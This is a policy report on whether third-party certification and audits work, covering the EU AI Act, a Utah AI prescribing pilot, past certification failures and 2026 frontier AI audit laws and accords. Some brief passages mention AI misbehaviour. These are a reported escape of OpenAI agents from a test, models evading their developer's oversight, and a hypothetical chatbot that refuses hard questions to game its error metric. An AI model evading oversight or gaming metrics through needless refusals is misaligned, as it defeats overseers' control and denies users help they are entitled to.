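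Suppliers could test whether certification speeds adoption using records that many already keep. Suppose a customer normally takes eight weeks to review an AI product, and a certificate cuts this to three. Customers who would have bought anyway then start five weeks sooner, so adoption speeds up even if the number of customers stays the same. But if the supplier delays its launch by 26 weeks to get the certificate, customers who were ready to buy at the original launch date start 21 weeks later. The overall effect depends on how many customers are ready to buy early and how many come later. A supplier that launched first and got the certificate afterwards would avoid most of this loss, and could compare review times before and after certification.

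### The cost and delay of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before they go on sale. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the supplier does this check itself. Independent assessors, called notified bodies, are involved mainly when the AI is part of a product that already needs their approval, such as a medical device, and for some biometric systems. Much of the Act's cost therefore comes from regulation rather than third-party certification.

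When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these costs equal 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value, which most suppliers could probably afford.

Small firms face a larger cost if they have no quality management system, the set of documented procedures that the Act requires. In a supporting study for the Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that creating one would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,000 a year. Using the lower figure, the total over five years is roughly €550,000, which is €550 per system for a supplier that sells 1,000 in that time and €11,000 for one that sells 50. Firms that already have such procedures would pay much less. All these figures are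 forecasts from before ChatGPT's release, so they are a poor guide to what suppliers will pay.

Nobody can measure the effect on adoption because the main duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, the National Law Review reported that month. One reason was that the technical standards were not ready, so firms would have had to prove that they met requirements whose details were unsettled, much like makers of the first device of a new kind when they apply to the FDA.

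The delay spares suppliers some costs for now, but it also means that users such as hospitals and employers must wait longer to learn what the law will require. Among EU firms that had considered AI and decided against it, the share citing unclear legal consequences had already risen slightly, from 52.5 per cent in 2024 to 53.6 per cent in 2025.

The new dates could let researchers measure the effect of the Act as a whole. They could compare the use of AI in hiring with its use in similar office work that the Act does not treat as high-risk, before and after the duties begin in December 2027. They would need to start collecting data well before then, because firms may change their plans in advance. To isolate the effect of third-party checks, they would have to compare systems that a notified body must assess with systems that suppliers may assess themselves.

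### An AI prescriber in Utah

A pilot in Utah is a clearer case of checks making a use of AI possible. Since 5 October 2026, the state has allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported that month. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards. After that, a doctor checks only a weekly sample.

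This arrangement limits the possible harm while evidence is still scarce. If doctors find no serious mistake among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 500 patients without a serious mistake, that upper limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. Patients do not have to wait for a long trial to finish, and the state can stop the pilot if the results are bad.

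The weekly sample offers much weaker protection. Suppose the system treats 1,000 patients a week and makes a serious mistake with 5 of them, and a doctor checks 50 cases. On average, the doctor will see one mistake every four weeks, by which time the system will have made 20. This may be acceptable for acne creams, but probably not for drugs with dangerous side effects.

The state's permission for the pilot to operate is also more like a licence than third-party certification. The doctors' review is third-party assurance only if the doctors are independent of the company. Permission increased use because the system could not otherwise have prescribed without a doctor's visit. Most AI products need no such permission, so a certificate could not increase their use in the same way.

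A single pilot, even a perfect one, would prove little about whether review affects adoption. Acne creams are among the safer things to prescribe, and Utah was already unusually open to AI prescribing, having let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications. The state might have allowed the system with less review, and patients might have used it just as much. To find out whether review matters, researchers would need to compare several similar pilots with different amounts of review and record how many patients were offered the AI system and how many accepted.

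## Field studies of whether certificates are accurate

Nobody seems to have published records of how often certified AI systems fail compared with uncertified ones. In other industries, researchers have independently checked certificates by testing websites for spyware, remeasuring factories' pollution after audits, and tracking which mortgage securities defaulted. Many of the certificates were wrong, usually in favour of whoever had paid for them.

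A comparison of certified and uncertified firms can confuse selection, where better firms are more likely to apply and pass, with improvement, where firms get better in order to pass. Suppose certified hiring tools wrongly reject 2 per cent of good applicants and uncertified ones reject 4 per cent. An employer choosing a tool can use this difference whatever its cause, but a government that wants to make certification compulsory needs to know the cause. If the difference arose only because careful developers applied more often, forcing the others to apply would achieve nothing unless the certifier rejected bad tools or made their developers fix them.

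### TRUSTe's privacy seal

TRUSTe sold a seal that websites displayed to show that they handled personal data responsibly. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with the seal were safer than others. He looked up the ratings of about half a million popular sites from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed programs from the sites on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

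Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the 528,457 sites without it. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less if it had the seal.

Certified sites might have done worse only because they were more complex and so had more that SiteAdvisor could flag. Edelman adjusted for each site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org, then repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. Among these sites, the link between the seal and untrustworthiness was weaker but still statistically significant. The size of the gap also depends on which TRUSTe members are counted. Of the 1,554 certified sites on TRUSTe's list in January 2006, 3.4 per cent were untrustworthy.

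None of the 28 sites TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy, although Edelman had to judge them by their later behaviour. He suggests that these reputable early members taught the public to trust the seal, and that worse sites that joined later benefited from this trust. TRUSTe did little to stop them, relying mainly on sites' descriptions of their own practices and on complaints from users. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

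A competing privacy seal, BBBOnline, cost about as much as TRUSTe's but had stricter requirements. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that handles consumer complaints, and have a satisfactory record there. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites (1 per cent) were untrustworthy, although the difference from other sites was not statistically significant. The stricter checks were slow, and BBBOnline had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed the scheme to new applicants.

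In reply to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every site had to change something before it passed. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy, and that two of the four bad sites Edelman had named were no longer members. Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of those two, Maxmoolah, had held the seal for at least 13 months. A tester who gave Maxmoolah an email address received 485 messages in a week.

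Edelman and TRUSTe could both be right. Maxmoolah's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so its certificate may have been correct under TRUSTe's standard. But visitors who took the seal as a general sign of safety were misled. Edelman did not compare the same sites before and after certification, so TRUSTe could have improved every site it certified even if its members remained worse than average.

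### Why a lax seal attracts bad sites

Edelman points out that certifiers like TRUSTe earned a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection. Suppose, for example, that 50 of 1,000 online shops are dishonest, and that a seal costs 5,000 a year and brings a typical shop 300 extra customers. A typical honest shop earns 10 from each, or 3,000 in total, so the seal is not worth buying. A dishonest shop also sells customers' personal data, so it earns 40 from each, or 12,000 in total, and wants the seal. Suppose also that 95 honest shops would gain enough extra customers to want the seal, and that the certifier never rejects an honest shop.

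| Certifier's check | Dishonest shops certified | Dishonest share of certified shops | Dishonest share of other shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 34% | 0% |
| Catches 80%, charges only shops that pass | 10 | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| Catches 80%, charges every applicant | 0 | 0% | 5.5% |

If only shops that pass have to pay, a dishonest shop loses almost nothing by applying. All 50 dishonest shops apply, and 10 pass. Certified shops are then about twice as likely to be dishonest as uncertified ones, even though the check catches four out of five dishonest applicants. If every applicant has to pay, a dishonest shop would spend 5,000 for an expected gain of only 2,400, so it does not apply.

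TRUSTe could have raised its standards, but it would have lost members. Edelman notes that TRUSTe's low standards fit Lizzeri's model, in which a certifier prefers to reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimum.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that an auditor's report depends on who chooses and pays the auditor comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants that hired and paid private audit firms. They randomly moved about half of these plants to a new system for two years, with four changes:

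- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

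Under the old system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors were probably inventing some of their readings. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but in the repeat measurements 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit.

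The table combines Duflo and colleagues' estimates for all the pollutants they studied.

| System | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 56% |
| New | 67% | 62% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were more likely to report violations at plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

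The old system had many rules meant to keep auditors honest. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their approval every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their approval for a false report. These rules did not prevent widespread false reporting while plants could choose lenient auditors. This is a reason to doubt that professional standards for AI assessors, which Britain plans to start with, or formal independence rules in AI audit laws will be enough.

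More accurate reports also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. The researchers assigned plants at random, so the difference did not arise because cleaner plants chose the new system. However, a few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

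The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report. An accurate audit may change little if nobody acts on it. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70 per cent of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time when it was up to one and a half times the limit.

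Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of random assignment alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The changes probably also depend on each other. A randomly assigned auditor still has a reason to invent readings if the fee does not cover the cost of measuring, and even a well-paid auditor can invent them and keep the money if nobody repeats the measurements.

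In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials a choice of assignment. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the benefits could fade if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors. They also suggested longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they probably would with AI developers.

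### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. The grades work much like certificates, because regulators use them to help decide what banks and pension funds can hold. The company that issues a bond usually chooses and pays the agency.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the ratings that Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) gave to the same corporate bonds. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while S&P charged investors until 1974, when it also began charging issuers. Before S&P switched, Moody's ratings were higher. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the two no longer differed. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

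Issuers who pay may also share more private information, so these higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate. But it is not obvious why sharing more information would raise ratings only where the conflict of interest was strongest.

The most expensive failure involved securities made from mortgages. Banks pooled mortgages and sold the income in slices, with the safest slices paid first. They then repackaged many of the lower-rated slices into new securities called CDOs. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the rating agencies gave much of the result their top rating, AAA. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) reports that Moody's downgraded 36,346 slices of mortgage and other loan securities in 2007 and 2008, and that nearly a third of these had been AAA.

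Benmelech and Dlugosz found some evidence that issuers had shopped for ratings. Agencies were more likely to downgrade slices that only one agency had rated, as one would expect if issuers had approached several agencies and used the most generous rating. However, two or three agencies had rated more than 80 per cent of slices, so shopping cannot explain most of the failure.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that AAA slices of collateralized debt obligations defaulted more often when both Moody's and S&P had rated them than when only one had. Agencies raised their ratings above what their own models supported when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. A second certificate may therefore add little assurance if both certifiers are competing for the same client.

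The agencies also made a modelling error that an honest certifier could have made. Suppose a security fails only if two loans both default, and each has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, the security has a 1 per cent chance of failing. If the loans always default together, for example because both depend on house prices, the chance is 10 per cent. Benmelech and Dlugosz think that neglecting such common causes was one of the main reasons for the collapse. An AI certifier could make the same mistake by assuming that two safeguards fail independently when the same attack defeats both.

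The agencies had little financial reason to look for such errors. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee reported that the three largest agencies' annual revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products.

Charging investors instead might not solve the problem. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors lean towards what those investors want, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors in the rated company reduces this bias. Gujarat's central pool avoided both kinds of pressure.

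The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends the system in which issuers pay for ratings, pointing out that even among mortgage securities, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. But ratings can rank risks correctly and still understate them all. If 10 per cent of AAA securities and 50 per cent of BBB securities defaulted, the ranking would be correct, but it would still badly mislead an investor who expected AAA to be almost riskless.

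Carbon offset projects, which sell credits for emissions they claim to prevent, also usually choose and pay their own auditors. Giles and Coglianese (2025) write in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* that more than 80 per cent of issued credits might not reflect real reductions. In related research, they examined 95 projects that auditors had approved. Verra, which registered the projects, objects in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers chose these 95 from 2,485 registered projects because they were known to have overstated their credits. The objection is fair if the 95 projects are used to estimate how often auditors fail, but it does not explain why auditors approved them.

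### The PIP breast implants

About 300,000 women received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared to regulators. TÜV Rheinland, one of the German TÜV companies, was PIP's notified body and had certified its quality system.

According to a 2017 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from TÜV. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

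This could have happened even if TÜV Rheinland had been strict, because it was checking a description of how PIP made implants, and PIP could prepare a false one before each visit. A test of implants taken from a hospital's stock would have been much harder to fake. The Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to test products or make surprise visits, although they had to act on signs of a problem. The EU's 2017 medical device rules now require a surprise visit at least once every five years.

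A certificate for a company's AI management procedures has the same weakness. Even a certificate based on product tests could be misleading if the developer submits one version of a model and sells another. To detect this, the certifier would have to test the system customers use, without telling the developer when.

### Ratings that hospitals and fund managers can game

An accurate measurement can still mislead if firms can choose what goes into it. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on how many patients died after heart bypass surgery at each hospital. The figures accounted for how ill patients were, but surgeons could see signs of frailty that the records missed. David Dranove and three other economists found in 2003 that doctors and hospitals in these states shifted surgery towards healthier patients. The report cards also helped match patients with suitable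 hospitals, but on balance patients' health got worse and spending rose, at least in the short run.

Suppose a surgeon has 90 ordinary patients, 2 per cent of whom die after surgery, and 10 frail ones, 20 per cent of whom die. The overall death rate is 3.8 per cent. If the surgeon turns away the frail patients, the published rate falls to 2 per cent. But if 40 per cent of frail patients die without surgery, the expected number of deaths among all 100 patients rises from 3.8 to 5.8. An AI developer could similarly lower a medical chatbot's error rate by having it refuse difficult questions, even if users would be better off with an imperfect answer.

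Financial firms can also adjust a product to suit the test. Griffin and Nickerson (2020) found that managers of securities made from company loans traded in ways that made the securities look safer by the rating agencies' criteria, and concluded that the securities were considerably riskier than their ratings suggested.

### Where outside checks improved safety

Restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known success story, but the evidence is weaker than it first appeared. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their latest inspection grade. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers paid attention to the grades, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 per cent. They concluded that restaurants had become cleaner, and that customers switching to better restaurants could not explain the whole fall.

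In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the fall in admissions with more data. The state's largest salmonella outbreak had hit southern California shortly before the grades appeared, and illness fell afterwards even in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. The higher inspection scores may still reflect cleaner kitchens, but there is no longer good evidence that the grades prevented illness.

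The evidence for workplace inspections is stronger. California's safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In 2012, Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson found that injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at these workplaces compared with similar eligible workplaces that were not selected, with no detectable job losses. These were government inspections that could lead to fines, not certificates, but they show that outside checks can make workplaces safer.

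Firms could not replace California's inspectors or Gujarat's reformed auditors with more lenient ones. The inspectors examined workplaces and the auditors measured pollution, without relying on firms' own descriptions. In both cases, a regulator could punish violations. BBBOnline's record suggests that a certifier paid by its clients can also be careful, but this evidence is weak because the comparison included only 287 sites.

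Careful checking was more expensive in Gujarat, where the new flat fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying. If the same is true of AI, small developers will find an accurate certificate harder to afford than a lax one.

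## What the laws and agreements of 2026 require of frontier AI developers

In 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, California passed rules for AI auditors, and six AI companies promised the White House to bring in outside assessors. In each case the developer chooses its own assessor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. None of these measures lets an assessor block the release of an unsafe model.

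The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further than either state. The table compares the California Assembly privacy committee's summary of the draft with the two states' laws.

| | Illinois | California | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must undergo an assessment | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million, every year | Nobody | Large frontier developers, twice a year |
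| Standard | The act's requirements, including that the developer follows its own safety framework | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | The act's requirements, and whether the developer's safety measures are adequate |
| Who chooses the assessor | The developer | The client, from a state register after 2028 | The developer, from federally licensed bodies |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | No guaranteed access, but the auditor must report gaps | Unredacted materials, staff and records |
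| Publication | A summary and a redacted report | None required | At least a summary of findings across developers |
| After a bad finding | The state can seek a penalty | The auditor suggests fixes | The regulator can refer the case for enforcement |

### Annual audits in Illinois

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of frontier AI developers. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls the act the only American AI law that requires a third-party audit, but New York City also requires one for hiring software. The bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

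The audit rule applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, each of these companies must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an independent third party every year to check that it complies. The revenue threshold spares start-ups the cost of an audit, so the rule is unlikely to be much of a barrier to entry. The threshold also exempts a small company with a very dangerous model, although that company must still report serious incidents.

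Catastrophic risk here covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth more than $1 billion. The harm must result from a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants falls outside the definition. The framework must cover risks from models that a developer uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. An auditor would therefore have reason to examine tests like the one from which OpenAI's agents allegedly escaped in July.

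The main weakness is the standard that developers are audited against. The act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, but lets the developer decide what level of danger triggers action and what that action is. A developer that wants good audit reports therefore has a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises to delay any model that gives useful help with biological weapons, and another promises only to "review the adequacy of safeguards" for such a model. The second company could release the model after a brief review and still get a clean report, while the first would fail its audit if it released the same model.

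Publishing the frameworks limits this problem somewhat, since anyone can compare them. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which would make it hard to quietly weaken a promise just before an audit.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the developer can replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. No state body approves the auditors, but they must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety.

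Auditors are entitled to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may allow them to read documents only on its premises and may forbid notes or copies. The act does not expressly give auditors the right to interview staff or test models, though an auditor could argue that a model counts as necessary material.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer chooses what to redact, for example to protect trade secrets or security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. It must also send copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, but these are redacted too. An official who suspects that a developer has hidden an embarrassing finding may therefore have to dispute the redaction without seeing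 the redacted text.

A bad report has no automatic consequences. The auditor describes any material deviations and recommends improvements, and the attorney general can then sue a developer that broke its own framework. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even the smallest company covered by the audit rule takes in about $1.4 million a day, more than the maximum first penalty. Publicity may worry developers more than the penalty. Injured people cannot sue under the act, but they keep their other legal rights and might use a published report as evidence of carelessness.

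A favourable report would be a certificate in the broad sense, because an independent body would be stating that an organisation had substantially complied with a standard. But customers could easily mistake it for a finding that the organisation's models were safe, and two developers with equally good reports might have promised very different levels of care.

### California's rules for auditors

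California's two laws set rules for auditors but do not require any AI company to hire one. CIO Dive notes that companies could already commission independent tests. The laws might make such tests more credible and make it easier for the state to require audits later.

SB 813 now requires a state agency to decide which auditors qualify as "independent verification organizations". Its first version made certification a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The agency must publish its criteria by January 2028, after consulting working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. To qualify, an auditor would have to show technical expertise and independence from its clients. The enacted text allows auditors to charge market rates but prohibits fees that depend on their findings. This arrangement is close to accreditation. The law also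 states that the state does not endorse any AI system.

The legislature removed the part of the bill that most resembled certification. The version that the Assembly's privacy committee examined in July would have had a seven-member commission write a minimum standard, and an advanced standard for systems that substantially exceeded the legal requirements. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that the advanced standard would give more careful developers "a credible way to show it". It could have worked as a signal in this way if careless developers found it hard to meet. The California Chamber of Commerce objected, fairly it seems, that no seven people could have the expertise to oversee standards for everything from medicine to transport. TechNet worried that states would adopt conflicting versions of best practice.

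A change in how the law defines audits may matter even more. An earlier draft defined the audits it covered as checks on whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final version defines them as checks on the internal controls needed to comply with state law. The focus has therefore moved from products towards procedures, although approved auditors must still show that they can assess a system's risks.

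The companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, nobody may sell or conduct one of these audits in California without registering. To register, auditors pay a fee and provide information such as their qualifications, the standards they use and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, but they need not pass an examination. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to fix the problem.

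Some of the rules address weaknesses in the Illinois act. An auditor may not evaluate controls it designed, or assign anyone to an audit who worked on the same matters for the client in the previous year. The audit report must state what the auditor did not assess and where it lacked evidence or access. If customers saw this statement, they would be less likely to mistake a narrow audit for a general endorsement. Accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules mostly by following their profession's standards, which gives accounting firms an advantage over new specialist auditors.

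But customers may never see the report, because the auditor only has to give it to the client. A company that receives a bad report can keep it private, hire another auditor and publish the second report if it is better. Registration alone does not prevent this kind of certificate shopping.

Illinois developers will need auditors from January 2028, a year before California's register has to open. In a letter opposing AB 1405, four business groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive standards and enough resources for complex audits. The Assembly committee concluded from this letter that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of rules about who may conduct them. Earlier versions of several California bills, including the state's 2025 frontier AI law, required audits, but the versions that passed did not. A shortage of auditors may be less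 serious in Illinois than it was for medical devices in Europe, because the Illinois act probably covers only a few companies.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licences for AI auditors and recommend a law. The coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on the Illinois and California bills, expects Virginia to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. DLA Piper describes a related law, SB 384, which requires officials to evaluate whether such a scheme is feasible and what effect it would have, and they could conclude that Virginia should not adopt one.

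### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists four layers of protection: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. "Morally binding" means the companies have no legal duty to comply.

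Outside assessors are supposed to judge whether a company's controls work. This may be a better test than the one in Illinois, because a company can follow its own plan even if the plan does not work. But Desai says the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. One signatory could invite experts to attack its systems for a month, another could hire the consultancy that designed its controls to review the paperwork, and both could say they had kept their promise.

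Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships and independent review of their work. Her company sells AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, so these proposals deserve some caution, but her description of the gap does not depend on them. She also argues that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each lack knowledge that the other group has. A specialist in attacking models may miss that nobody at the company reads the safety reports, and an accountant may not recognise a dangerous model.

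Under the accord, a company's own staff respond to the findings, overseen by an independent committee of its board. The board can overrule a manager who wants to ignore a warning, but it answers to shareholders, who do not bear most of the harm to outsiders. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, developers could satisfy the Illinois act by following the federal rules, but only if those rules required audits at least roughly as strict as the act's.

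### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given some outside researchers much closer access than an ordinary customer or auditor would get. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

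METR has access similar to a bank examiner's, but it has no legal power over Anthropic. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its behaviour, and the bank cannot send the examiner away. METR is in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic invited it, though it can embarrass the company by publishing a critical report.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay can be justified, for instance when a report describes a security flaw that the company has not yet fixed, but it can also make a finding useless to customers. If an assessor finds a fault in a model that will be on sale for four months, and publication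 takes three, customers learn of the fault when they are about to stop using the model.

The agreed scope may restrict assessors more than redactions do, because readers can often see that a company has blacked out a paragraph but not which problems the assessor had no permission to look for. Publishing the agreed scope of each assessment, along with any request the company refused, would help. California's rule about reporting the limits of an audit would produce some of this information, but only for the company itself.

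Outside assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job.

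Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company has legitimate reasons to control how it shares secrets, even with an evaluator. But if employees are unsure what they may say, they will probably say less, and an assessor may miss a problem that several employees know about. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an assessor would reduce this risk. The Illinois act protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but it does not list outside auditors among the recipients.

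### Proposals for stronger oversight

The federal draft would correct some of the weaknesses in the Illinois act. A government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would license assessors and could suspend or revoke their licences. Assessors would judge whether a developer's safety measures were adequate, so a vague framework would no longer guarantee a good report. They could examine staff and records as well as documents, and the Center would receive their results. The Assembly committee notes that the draft comes from one Republican and one Democratic representative, but it was still a discussion draft in June 2026.

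Anthropic has proposed a stricter system. In 2024 it argued that governments and companies should experiment with third-party tests before making them a condition of release. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted binding rules modelled on those for aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

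Amodei's scheme is the closest of these to certifying the model itself, because a model would have to pass a test before sale. It is also a licence, so it is open to the usual objection that established companies, including Anthropic, can bear the cost more easily than their competitors. A threshold based on computing power would exempt most small developers, but not a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up. A pass mark also requires tests that reliably measure danger, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls such tests notoriously difficult to construct.

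A policy framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay describes the evaluators' role in more detail. Evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models, and publish a review stating whether they agreed with the report's conclusions and whether the redactions were appropriate. Developers generally could not restrict what evaluators published, except to protect confidential information.

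The same framework suggests that governments could fund evaluators, or that developers could pay into a common pool. Gujarat combined such a pool with random assignment. Anthropic's framework, the federal draft and the Illinois act all leave the developer to engage its own evaluator. With a common pool but no random assignment, an evaluator would no longer depend on one client for its income, but it might still need a reputation for leniency to get work.

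In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private body funded by its members, but it can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. A similar AI body could draw on the industry's expertise and update its tests faster than a legislature could. Leland's model suggests that its members might set the standard too high. For harm to outsiders, a standard set too low is the greater worry, because every member would save money if the standard ignored that harm. The government supervisor would need enough expertise of its own to notice either problem.

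The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse for AI evaluations. The clearinghouse could make it harder for developers to shop for assessors if they had to register each evaluation before it began, because evaluations with unfavourable results would still be on record. If developers could choose which results to submit, it would mostly receive favourable ones.

### Delays to releases

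The Illinois audit does not have to take place before a release. Suppose a developer releases new models in February, June and October, and its auditor visits every January. The February model will have been in use for eleven months when the auditor checks how the company assessed it, and two newer models will have replaced it. Customers do not have to wait for the audit to use a new model, so the audit does not protect the first of them.

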